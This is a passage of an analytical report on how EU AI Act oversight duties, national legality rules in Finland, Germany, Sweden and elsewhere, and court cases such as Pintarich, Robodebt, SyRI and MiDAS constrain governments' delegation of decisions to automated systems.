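It is also hard to check whether an overseer has real power. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that a regulator can see that an agency appointed and trained someone, but can hardly verify that this person can override a wrong result. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy and has a commercial interest in the problem, but the argument is sound. If caseworkers override one recommendation in a thousand, the system may be excellent or the caseworkers may have stopped reading its recommendations,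 and the agency's training records would look the same either way.

### Two people for remote biometric identification

Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the only case in which Article 14 requires humans to approve each result.

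However, EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Police and border forces are the most obvious government users of this technology, so national parliaments could remove much of the rule's practical effect.

Some protection would remain under the European Commission's *Article 26*. Police who use such a system to search recorded footage for a particular suspect generally need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours. They also may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the system's output. A human must therefore contribute something to the decision, although Article 26 does not specify how much.

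### What the agency must do

The housing benefit agency must assess the system's likely impact on fundamental rights before using it for the first time. The duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*. The agency must describe how it will use the system, whom the system will affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong.

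The GDPR often requires a data protection impact assessment for the same system, and the 2026 amendment lets the agency reuse the relevant parts in its fundamental rights assessment. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi welcomes the decision to keep the fundamental rights assessment but warns that reuse could narrow it to data protection risks. For example, a data protection assessment might deal thoroughly with who can see an applicant's income but barely address what happens to a family after a wrongful refusal.

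The agency must also register as a user of the system. If it finds that the system itself is missing from the EU's database of high-risk systems, the agency must not use it, which is one of the few rules in the Act that can block a deployment outright.

Once the system is running, Article 26 requires the agency to:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
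- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months;
- tell applicants that it uses the system to make decisions about them or to help make them; and
- suspend the system, and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, if it has reason to think that normal use endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

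Article 26 leaves the agency free to organise its own staff. It sets no minimum number of overseers or minimum time per case, so the agency largely decides how much staff time goes to oversight.

A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, according to Standard Intelligence's *Deployer handbook*. These figures mean less for a public agency, which has no turnover in the ordinary sense. As under the GDPR, each member state decides how far regulators may fine its public authorities. The Act does not list Article 27 among the breaches that carry this fine, so any penalty for skipping the impact assessment must come from national law. An order to withdraw the system would probably worry an agency more than a fine.

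### Where the time and money go

Most of the preparatory work falls on the supplier, which has to classify, test and document the system. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an outside certifier. The agency's own preparation is mainly the impact assessment, registration and training.

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission an estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of each system in certain high-risk categories. The figure is second-hand, from a trade news site, so it is only a rough guide. Spread over the agency's 100,000 claims, it comes to 24 to 40 cents a claim in the first year. A small council with 500 claims would pay about €48 to €81 a claim if it bore the whole cost, although a supplier with many customers could divide the cost among them.

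Human review costs far more than the paperwork. If an hour of a caseworker's time costs €40, spending three minutes on each of 100,000 claims a year costs €200,000, and spending half an hour on each costs €2 million. The paperwork might delay the start by some months, but the amount of review determines whether the agency saves money by automating. A government under pressure to cut costs therefore has a strong reason to keep reviews short, and Article 26 gives it wide discretion to do so.

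### Calling a system preparatory

Under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system can qualify for this exemption if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a human has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or prepares material for an assessment. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk.

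The German software that checks students' enrolment certificates might well qualify for this exemption, because it only checks a document. Sweden's model for selecting benefit applicants for investigation could not qualify, because it scores the applicants.

The housing benefit supplier might be tempted to replace its recommendation with a "case summary" that lists a claim's apparent weaknesses. A caseworker would still make every decision, so the supplier could call the summary preparatory. But a busy caseworker who sees three weaknesses and no strengths will probably treat the summary as a recommendation to refuse.

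The Commission's draft guidelines are meant to prevent this. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that they interpret the exemptions narrowly. Cuatrecasas adds that a component does not qualify if it belongs to a larger system whose combined outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. According to another law firm, Freshfields, only components that are genuinely separable and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose can stay outside the high-risk category. Bauer also reads the guidelines to mean that having a human reviewer does not exempt a system if the reviewer cannot in fact overturn its output.

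The main weakness is that the provider declares its own system exempt. It must document its reasons and register the system, and the authorities can ask to see the assessment. The 2026 amendment kept the registration requirement but dropped the summary of the grounds for exemption, so journalists and claimants' groups will be able to see which condition a provider relies on, but not its reasons. An agency that builds its own system decides for itself whether the system is exempt from Articles 14, 26 and 27.

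This could slow delegation in agencies that give up on automated recommendations and buy a document sorter instead. Other agencies could disguise their delegation by renaming the recommendations, and they would then be delegating as much as before with fewer safeguards.

### What binds today

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices; a duty concerning staff's AI literacy, weakened in July 2026 |
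| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining parts of the Act, but not the high-risk duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The literacy duty is the closest the Act currently comes to a rule about overseers. It used to require organisations to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Since July, organisations only have to support staff in developing that understanding, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

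Public authorities get a long transition period for older systems. A high-risk system already on the market before December 2027 is exempt from the new duties unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The exemption applies to each type and model, so it also covers copies sold later. If the housing benefit supplier sells its system to one agency in November 2027, another agency could buy the same unchanged model in 2029 and run it without the high-risk duties until August 2030. Suppliers therefore have a reason to bring systems to market before December 2027, and the Act could even speed up delegation for a while.

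Enforcement is also behind schedule. Member states had to designate their supervisory authorities by August 2025, but in the summer of 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found that several still had not. It listed a confirmed contact point for the Act in only five countries: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania.

### Whether a future duty can slow adoption

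A duty can influence decisions before it applies. An agency that signs a seven-year contract in 2026 will still be using the system in 2033, so its lawyers may prefer to wait until they know what the overseers will have to do. The amendment's preamble offers some support for this, because it attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to the late arrival of standards and national authorities, which implies that organisations were already bearing costs.

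This is weak evidence that governments adopted AI more slowly. The preamble is the lawmakers' justification for postponing the duties, and it names no public body that delayed or abandoned a system. Organisations may also not have prepared. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written before the postponement, a practitioner who helps deployers prepare for the Act described a common belief that compliance was the vendor's job, and said deployers often lacked evidence of how they used, monitored and logged their systems. Organisations that know little about Article 26 are unlikely to have slowed down because of it, though the IAPP article concerns smaller businesses and ministries may be more careful.

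Some agencies have probably waited, but the evidence does not show that many did. The exemption for older systems now gives agencies a reason to hurry.

### The dispute over the delay

The European Commission justified the postponement in its November 2025 proposal by pointing to missing standards, guidance, national authorities and certifiers. The standards are particularly important because a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. Without one, each provider has to guess what makes oversight "effective". If the duties had applied on time, providers that guessed wrong might have had to pay for compliance a second time by redesigning their products.

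The Commission originally wanted the start date to depend on when these materials were ready. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Fixed dates make planning easier, but the same problem will return if the standards are still missing in December 2027. The extra time also doesn't reduce the work much, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

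EDRi attributes the outcome to intense pressure from industry, Germany and their allies in Parliament and the Council. ECNL, a European group that defends civil society organisations, objects in *AI Omnibus* that the EU changed the law without a proper impact assessment or public consultation. The Commission did consult the public and a panel of small businesses, among others, but mainly about difficulties in carrying out the Act.

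Because of the delay, agencies have another 16 months in which they can introduce systems that assess benefit claims without the oversight that the Act was supposed to guarantee. Some of the governments that gain this time helped make the delay necessary by failing to appoint their authorities.

The speed of the amendment also matters for the reversal claim. It went from proposal to law in about eight months and took effect six days before the original deadline. If lawmakers can postpone a mandate that quickly once it looks expensive, the mandate does less to slow delegation than its text suggests.

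The supporting material remains incomplete. When the amendment took effect in late July, White & Case noted that many of the standards, guidelines and assessment procedures were still in development. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the Commission published its draft classification guidelines on 19 May 2026, although they were due by 2 February. In *Draft high-risk guidelines*, the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded expected the final version by the end of the year. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

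These guidelines cover only whether a system is high-risk. Separate guidance will cover what providers and deployers must do, and the amendment adds Article 26 to the subjects it must address. The EU's AI Office, which helps enforce the Act, must also produce a questionnaire for the fundamental rights assessment. A benefits agency planning for 2027 can therefore reasonably guess whether its system is high-risk, but it has much less guidance on how many overseers to hire, how to train them and how long they should spend on a claim.

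## Laws that require permission before an agency may automate

Besides the GDPR, the principle of legality may require a public authority to have a law before it automates. Under this principle, an authority may exercise public power only as the law provides. A tax office cannot invent a surcharge, even a sensible one, and a city cannot close a shop without a legal power to do so. The principle is much older than data protection law, and it also protects companies, whose data the GDPR does not cover.

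Lawyers disagree about what the principle implies for software. Some argue that the law assigns a decision to an authority, which may use whatever tools it likes as long as the result is correct. Others argue that legislators wrote the procedural rules with a human in mind. For example, those rules exclude officials who have a conflict of interest and make an individual answerable for mistakes. In their view, an agency that decides internally to replace the official with software makes many of these rules meaningless without asking parliament.

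Suksi, in *Lagbundenhetskravet vid automatiserat beslutsfattande i myndighetsverksamhet enligt finsk rätt*, separates three requirements of legality. A decision must have a basis in law, procedural safeguards must apply to it, and the law must set the conditions for its content. A program that calculates every pension correctly can meet the third requirement but fail the first two.

### Germany and South Korea

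Germany has required legal permission for fully automated administrative decisions since January 2017, when section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act took effect. An authority may issue such a decision only if a law expressly permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

The second condition rules out discretionary decisions, in which the law lets the official choose between outcomes. It also rules out decisions that depend on a judgement courts largely leave to the authority, such as the grade for an oral exam. For example, if its by-laws allowed it, a city could automate parking permits that it gives to anyone who lives in a district and owns a car, but not permits that officials "may" grant to non-residents in special circumstances.

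Section 35a does not itself authorise automation, and each area of administration needs its own permission. The section also matters less than its fame suggests, because tax and social benefits have separate procedural codes. Since 2017, those codes have let offices decide automatically unless an official has reason to handle the case. A need for discretion would normally be such a reason, but neither code repeats Section 35a's express ban on automating discretionary decisions. Germany therefore gave broad permission in the areas where a state makes most of its routine decisions, and kept the strict rule for the rest.

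South Korea adopted a similar rule in 2021. Article 20 of its General Act on Public Administration allows an authority to make decisions with a fully automated system if an Act provides for it, but not where the authority has discretion. Only the National Assembly can give this permission, whereas in Germany a regulation or by-law can be enough. Article 20 expressly covers systems that use AI.

The German text does not mention AI. Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen (2025), in *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary*, read it as leaving room for systems that learn from data. Machine learning can be useful even when the law allows only one correct answer, because the facts can be uncertain even when the rule is clear. The German software that checks students' enrolment certificates deals with this kind of uncertainty.

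### Finland automated first

Finland had no rule like section 35a. In a study for the Nordic Council of Ministers, legal scholars at the University of Helsinki describe how automated decisions became part of daily administration there with little attention from legislators. The technology was available, and no law expressly prohibited its use.

By the time parliament considered the bill, the Tax Administration was issuing at least 14.5 million automated decisions a year, according to the Constitutional Law Committee's opinion (Grundlagsutskottet, *Utlåtande GrUU 81/2022 rd*, 2022). About 5 million of them were ordinary income tax assessments for individuals. Kela, the social insurance institution, made about 200,000 automated decisions a year to stop or adjust basic unemployment allowance, 130,000 on student benefits and 70,000 to stop housing allowance.

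Finland has no constitutional court, so the Constitutional Law Committee, made up of members of parliament, has the main say on whether bills comply with the constitution. It first considered automated decisions in 2016, when reviewing an experiment in which Kela, the national benefits agency, would pay a basic income to 2,000 randomly selected people. The committee insisted that the law itself set out the basis of the selection and require publication of the program code. In 2018 and 2019 it raised broader objections to bills on immigration. The constitution requires any exercise of public power to be based on an Act, and the general laws on administration did not mention automated decisions.

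Liability was the hardest problem. Under section 118 of the Finnish constitution, officials answer personally for the lawfulness of what they do, and anyone whose rights an official violates can demand that the official be prosecuted. No official answers for an automated decision in this way. The government proposed to make the director general of the Immigration Service liable for every automated decision there, but the committee rejected this as an artificial construction because no director general could have known anything about the individual cases.

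Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman Maija Sakslin then examined the Tax Administration. In one case that Suksi describes, the software found a contradiction in a taxpayer's records and sent him several automatic requests for clarification, but failed to resolve it. It then charged him tax that he had already paid, with a 20 per cent surcharge and a late penalty, which the agency removed only after he complained. In another case, the software sent 11,000 farmers and other primary producers groundless letters threatening them with estimated tax bills. Every year the agency sent about 300,000 reminders for missing tax returns and made some 112,000 automated decisions based on estimates, and a case could go from the first letter to collection without a person being involved.

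In November 2019, Sakslin found the Tax Administration's procedure unlawful. Tax law mentioned automation only as a way of investigating a case, which did not authorise software to decide it. The Chancellor of Justice, who also supervises the legality of government, reached a similar conclusion about Kela in April 2021. Suksi reports that Kela admitted it lacked a sufficiently clear legal basis. The Chancellor objected to the missing law, an objection that would apply even to a flawless system. He did not suspect Kela of having failed to protect its customers' rights.

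### What stopped and what continued

These findings stopped some planned automation, but none that had already begun. In 2019 the Constitutional Law Committee told the government to examine whether a general law was needed before proposing any more bills on automated decisions in single branches of administration. This blocked the Immigration Service's plans, even though it offered to automate only decisions in the applicant's favour and to leave asylum and other matters of judgement to named officials.

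Ahonen and Erkkilä, in *Transparency in algorithmic decision-making*, interviewed twelve officials, researchers and activists in 2020. One interviewee said that the clauses on automated decisions had been removed from the immigration bill. Another said that this left the Immigration Service in limbo, because its plans and budget assumed growing automation. Two anonymous interviews are weak evidence of how large the effect was, but they describe an agency in a democracy that wanted to delegate decisions and could not because no law allowed it.

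The tax and benefits systems apparently kept running after Sakslin's ruling. The figure of 14.5 million automated tax decisions a year comes from the 2022 bill, almost three years later. If the rate was similar throughout, the Tax Administration made about 50 million automated decisions between the ruling and the new law of May 2023. In a comment on the draft bill, the Ombudsman's office repeated Sakslin's regret that the agency had introduced automation so widely without a proper legal study (Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia, 2022).

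One reason is that the Ombudsman can reprimand or even prosecute officials but cannot annul a decision or order an agency to switch off a system. The other is that officials would have needed about 1.2 million hours a year to take over the Tax Administration's automated decisions, even at five minutes per decision. When an agency automates that much work, the lack of legal authorisation becomes a reason to pass a law quickly.

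The principle of legality therefore restrained an agency that asked for permission to automate more than it restrained the Tax Administration and Kela, which had not asked and lost little as a result.

### What the Finnish law permits

Finland's parliament passed general legislation that took effect on 1 May 2023. Agencies had 18 months to bring existing systems into line, up from 12 in the government's bill, because experts had found 12 months too short. Unlike section 35a, the Finnish law itself authorises automation, so an agency that meets its conditions needs no further Act for each benefit or tax.

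An agency may automate a decision only if the case needs no individual consideration, or if an official has already dealt with the parts that need it. Suppose two people share a flat and one of them claims housing benefit. Deciding whether they form one household may require judgement, so an official does that. The software can then apply the income limits, calculate the amount and issue the decision.

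Finland lets software decide alone only if it follows processing rules that people have written in advance on the basis of the applicable law. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) calls such systems "hand-coded" and distinguishes them from systems that learn their rules from data. According to the Administration Committee's report on the bill (Förvaltningsutskottet, *Betänkande FvUB 39/2022 rd*, 2022), this requirement in practice excludes self-learning AI from deciding alone, although AI may help the official who prepares a case.

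Hand-coded rules are easier to trace to a statute, but they can still be unfair or hard to understand. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that thousands of rules can interact in ways that nobody can follow. They also describe how a rule that refuses a benefit after six months without work could disadvantage women on maternity leave, even though it doesn't mention sex.

The law also sets several procedural conditions:

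- The agency must document the processing rules, who is responsible for them and how it has made sure that they are lawful.
- It must make a formal decision to put the system into use, and it must then monitor quality and see that errors are corrected.
- It must tell the person that the decision was automated.
- The person must be able to ask the agency for a free review, which a human normally carries out.

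No one is accountable for deciding an individual case. The documentation addresses this liability problem by naming the people accountable for writing, testing and monitoring the rules.

The weak point is that each agency decides for itself which cases need individual consideration. Under the original bill, an automated decision would have been lawful if the agency had judged beforehand that no individual consideration was needed, even if that judgement was wrong. The Constitutional Law Committee (Grundlagsutskottet) objected, and the Administration Committee changed the wording so that lawfulness depends on whether the case actually needs individual consideration. However, the agency still makes the first judgement, and few people can check it. According to a paper written for the Nordic Council of Ministers, the board overseeing these systems has very limited powers to issue binding orders,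 and lawmakers dropped some of the powers originally planned for it.

Tax and customs authorities soon got an exception, which since January 2024 has allowed them to automate certain reviews as well as first decisions. The bill's drafters said they wanted to preserve what the Tax Administration was already doing. Parliament heard 27 expert opinions on this bill, compared with more than 60 on the general one, although the special law allows more automation.

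### Sweden's general permission

Sweden allowed automated decisions in a few words, while Finland needed two new chapters of legislation. Section 28 of Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, provides that a decision may be made by one official, by several together, or automatically. It does not exclude discretionary decisions or machine learning. Agencies need no further permission to decide without an official, but they must still follow other rules, including the duties to investigate a case properly and give reasons.

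| Country | Source of the permission | Discretionary decisions | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | A further law, regulation or by-law | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| South Korea, Article 20 | A further Act | Excluded | Expressly included |
| Finland | The general law itself | Excluded unless an official has assessed the parts that need judgement | Excluded from deciding alone |
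| Sweden | The general law itself | Not expressly excluded | Not expressly excluded |

Finland and Sweden are both wealthy Nordic democracies, and Swedish law shaped Finland's administration for centuries. Both are also bound by Article 22 of the GDPR, so EU law cannot explain why Finland is so much stricter about permission. Mäntylä and colleagues give a better explanation when they discuss liability. Finland relies heavily on the criminal liability of individual officials, so it had to identify a person responsible for each automated decision, while its neighbours rely less on such liability and had less of a problem. They also conclude that EU law now matters more than national legal culture. That may be true of safeguards such as human oversight, but their own comparison suggests otherwise for permission.

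Sweden's auditors counted 121 million automated decisions in 2019, or about 12 per resident, while the Finnish tax and benefit figures come to fewer than three per resident. But the Swedish count covers thirteen agencies, while the Finnish one covers only the Tax Administration and a few groups of Kela decisions. Agencies also differ in what they count as a decision. The comparison therefore cannot show that Finland's stricter rules reduced automation, especially as Finland began automating most of these decisions before it had any rules.

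Hungary is an electoral autocracy, yet its law resembles Finland's more than Sweden's law does, which complicates any link between permission rules and democracy. According to Mäntylä and colleagues, a Hungarian authority may automate a decision only if the decision requires no discretion, the authority has all the data, and no other party has an opposing interest. If the application is not electronic, an Act or a government decree must also allow automation.

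A government can authorize automation much more easily if it can issue the decree itself than if it needs parliament's consent. Hungarian law also encourages speed by requiring an automated decision within 24 hours, compared with eight days for a simple case handled by an official and 60 days for a full procedure. If the law rules out an appeal against an automated decision, the applicant can only ask the authority to examine the case again in full, a restriction that would be unconstitutional in Finland.

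### Whether permission slows agencies or frees them

Requiring permission can speed up delegation as well as slow it. An agency with a clear legal basis no longer has to fear that an ombudsman will condemn its system after the agency has paid for it. The Finnish legislation had this purpose. The Finnish parliament's Administration Committee (Förvaltningsutskottet) described the bill as a way to make automated decisions possible and promote digitalisation, and left each agency free to choose whether to use them.

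The Immigration Service best supports this argument. It had a plan and a budget but no law, so an authorisation would have removed its main obstacle. Kela also told the Chancellor of Justice that it wanted special legislation on top of a general law, which suggests that it saw legal rules as useful.

The argument is much weaker for agencies that had already automated. The Tax Administration gained legal security in 2023, but it also had to document its processing rules and make formal decisions to use its systems. According to research for the Nordic Council of Ministers, the law legitimised the status quo. Sweden's agencies had also started long before section 28, so the law cannot have caused most of their automation. Nobody appears to have compared the number of new systems before and after either law, which would be the obvious test.

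Legal permission probably speeds up delegation when cautious agencies are waiting for it, and has little effect when bolder agencies have already automated without it. But a law that lets an agency use one technology can also keep it from using the next. Finland's 2023 law gave rule-based software a secure legal basis just as large language models were becoming useful for office work. An agency that wants a language model to decide claims alone now has to wait for parliament to change the law.

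### The first Finnish step towards AI

Finnish agencies had used chatbots to advise the public for years before legislation first regulated them in 2023. The legislation required agencies to make sure in advance that a chatbot's information was correct and its language appropriate. Agencies can do this when staff write all the answers, but it is hardly possible when a language model composes a new reply to every question.

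The rule therefore blocks many uses of AI, as the Finnish Government acknowledges in its bill *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi digitaalisten palvelujen tarjoamisesta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2026). The bill would let agencies use AI to advise the public if they check that the advice is lawful before launching the service and monitor it afterwards. Agencies would also have to assess the effects on people's legal protection and on discrimination, and give customers access to a human adviser.

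The Finance Ministry set up a project to remove legal obstacles to digitalisation in June 2024, and the law should take effect in January 2027 or soon after. Even if parliament keeps to that schedule, the restriction will have lasted more than three and a half years. The government now has a practical reason to hurry, because an official working group found that new technology could help agencies maintain their services with fewer staff. The Constitutional Law Committee, whose objections delayed automation in 2019, has also urged the government to finish the work on AI advice.

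The Finnish bill does not let AI decide cases. If a chatbot produced an official decision, the stricter 2023 law would apply, and a language model could not meet that law's requirement for rules written in advance. An agency can already use AI to help prepare a housing benefit claim, and it could soon let a model explain the benefit to claimants, but an official must still make any decision that the written rules cannot settle.

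## Courts, reasons and appeals once a system is in use

Finland's ombudsman could condemn the Tax Administration's automated decisions but, unlike a court, could not annul them. In judicial review, courts examine whether official decisions, human or automated, were lawful and may set them aside. Most of the rules they apply are older than computers and do not require human oversight. These rules still make delegation risky, because an agency can lose in court if it cannot explain a decision or did not hear the person affected before making it.

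A claimant can usually challenge only a decision that an agency has already made, so judicial review might not delay the agency's first AI system, even if it discourages a second.

### What a court looks for

Canadian immigration officers process large numbers of visa applications using a tool called Chinook. The immigration department describes it as an Excel-based tool that displays case data conveniently and neither uses AI nor recommends outcomes. Lawyers have nevertheless challenged many refusals that officers wrote with it. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) surveys the rulings, which show how courts apply the traditional grounds of review to software.

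The most productive ground for challenging these decisions is the duty to give reasons. In Canada, a decision must be justified, transparent and intelligible. An officer refused one student, Safarian, with notes that consisted largely of stock phrases, apparently generated by Chinook. The judge said a court must be able to see that the officer had considered the case and why he reached his conclusion, but did not object to stock phrases as such. The judge set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical. Another applicant, Khosravi, won because the officer's reasons hardly responded to her fairly detailed explanation of her study plan and change of career.

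Applicants have had less success with the right to be heard, which entitles people to put their case to the decision-maker. One applicant, Raja, argued that Chinook made the process unfair because it let an officer extract information and generate notes so quickly. The court wanted evidence that the tool had made the officer miss something important or had denied Raja a hearing, and he had none. This test is hard for applicants to meet because the department holds most of the evidence about how its tool affects officers.

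The third ground is fettering, which means fixing in advance how a discretion will be used. An official who has discretion must consider each case and remain willing to depart from any general policy. Software that refuses everyone below a certain score would break this rule if the law said that the official "may" grant the application. In *Mehrara*, a 2024 case, the applicants raised fettering among their concerns about Chinook. The court found no fettering, but overturned the refusal because the reasons did not answer the applicants' detailed evidence. Legislators can remove this ground by writing the software's formula into the law, which leaves the official no discretion to fetter.

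The applicants in *Mehrara* also wanted the court to see the working notes and risk indicators that Chinook had generated. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the judge considered them irrelevant because the mismatch between the evidence and the reasons was enough to decide the case, but he cautioned that routinely deleting such material might not be good practice.

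None of these rulings stopped the department from using Chinook. In an earlier case, *Haghshenas*, the court held that a decision's reasonableness does not depend on whether AI was involved. An agency that loses in court can therefore keep using the tool and explain its decisions better in its letters.

Winning in court may not help an applicant much, because the court normally sends the case back for a new decision. An immigration lawyer told CJME, a Canadian radio station, about an Afghan refugee who won in court but then received a second decision that copied the reasons and the error from the first. The refugee went back to court and, after more than a year and a half, still had no hearing date. Lawyers blame automation for the surge in immigration litigation, but the immigration department disputes that explanation.

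### *Pintarich* and whether anyone made a decision

These grounds all assume that there is a decision to review, but an official letter may not contain one, as the Australian taxpayer Joseph Pintarich found. He owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An officer spoke to both men, then typed some details into a template and had the system send a letter, which the officer did not read. The letter said that the office would accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43, including interest, if Pintarich paid it by 30 January 2015. He showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him that it had sent the letter in error and that he still owed most of the interest.

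Pintarich lost by two judges to one in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The majority agreed with him that the letter, read naturally, meant the payment would settle the whole debt. But they held that a decision to cancel interest requires an official to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly. The officer had never reached the conclusion he expressed. He thought he was only giving Pintarich time to pay the tax, and wrongly believed that he had no authority to cancel so much interest.

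The majority took this test from an earlier dispute about when a refugee tribunal's decision became final. They accepted that the test might not suit every legal question, and that the result could seem unfair and make official letters less reliable. But they said such a mix-up was unlikely to happen often.

Justice Kerr, dissenting, was sceptical of that prediction. Government departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions and involved humans only on review, so he thought a definition based on mental processes was rapidly becoming "an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the officer's conduct was within the agency's normal practices and whether people outside the agency would understand the letter as a decision. Both were true of Pintarich's letter. Kerr compared the officer to someone who dictates a letter, receives a garbled version and signs it without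 checking. He thought an agency should not be able to disown such a letter because its official had privately intended something else.

Kerr's approach is easier to apply to an automated agency. If the majority's test applied generally, an agency would make fewer legal decisions the more it automated. People could not rely on a favourable letter, and an unfavourable one might have no legal force, although most recipients would probably obey it. Pintarich's attempt to take the case to Australia's High Court failed. Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* warned that the tax office could now use the same argument in other disputes about automated correspondence.

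Parliament can avoid the problem by providing that a computer's output counts as the agency's decision. The Attorney-General's Department has found 46 instances of Australian primary legislation that authorise automated decisions. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, now tells departments in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. Australia has thus moved closer to Germany and Finland, which require this kind of authority.

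### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover welfare that people had supposedly received by understating their income. Its software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$500 a fortnight. The software would count that A$500 as undeclared income for each fortnight she was on benefits, and she could receive a demand for money she did not owe.

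The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, an Australian trade publication. The government collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, The New Daily reported in 2023.

A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income calculation provisions of the Social Security Act, according to an overview by APRA (2024), the country's financial regulator. An official who averaged income by hand would have broken the same provisions, but automation let the government repeat the mistake hundreds of thousands of times.

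A summary of *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records that the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the Australian government continued it for almost three more years. The commission also heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income, and the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year. In 2020 the government reduced the affected debts to zero and settled a class action.

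A second settlement in September 2025 brought the total cost of repayment and compensation to A$2.4 billion, according to RNZ (2025). That figure overstates the deterrent, because much of it is money the government should never have collected or demanded. The timeline in The Conversation lists A$751 million in refunds, A$112 million in interest and A$475 million from the second settlement. The interest and the second settlement, which total about A$587 million, are closer to a penalty. A minister who expected only to return the money if a court ruled against a doubtful scheme might think it worth trying.

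### SyRI

The Dutch government used System Risk Indication (SyRI) to detect fraud involving benefits, allowances and taxes. It combined personal data from different public bodies and flagged people who might merit investigation. Unlike Robodebt's averaging, it operated under a specific law, in force since 2014.

In February 2020, The Hague District Court held that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, as the court explains in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*. The judges found the government's interests too weak to justify the intrusion into people's privacy, according to ESCR-Net (2020), a network of human rights groups. They ordered the government to stop using SyRI.

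It is difficult to say how many people SyRI affected. It did not refuse benefits or demand money, so there was no list of people to refund, and those whose data it analysed might never have known. The case was possible partly because organisations could bring it without waiting for an individual who had been refused benefits.

The state did not appeal the ruling, which ended the system and its legal basis. But the government was still interested in combining data to find suspects, and in 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law on data sharing between public bodies and private partners, which opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

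### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency let software decide whether benefit claimants had committed fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost US$47 million, began making these findings in October 2013 and also checked six years of earlier claims. The state later acknowledged that 93 per cent of the findings that no human had reviewed were wrong, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. By then, the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings were false, and was still reviewing others.

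The state took money from people's wages and tax refunds based on these findings. The plaintiffs in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, filed in 2015, argued that it had done so without due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure (State of Michigan, 2022). Their complaint concerned the right to be heard, and it would have been just as strong if clerks had made the findings.

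The automatic findings in the case ended in August 2015, after 23 months. A judge gave final approval to a US$20 million settlement in January 2024, and about 3,000 people shared it, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). The agency had initially estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). A lawyer in a separate suit expected more than 35,000 people to have fraud findings reversed and many of them to receive refunds.

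In 2022 Michigan's unemployment agency announced that it would spend US$78 million to replace MiDAS with new software, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*. By then the agency was being criticised for missing real fraud as well as for making false accusations, because it had paid billions of dollars to fraudsters during the COVID-19 pandemic. An audit also found more than US$245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or in nursing homes. Such criticism gives an agency good reason to automate fraud detection again, despite the litigation.

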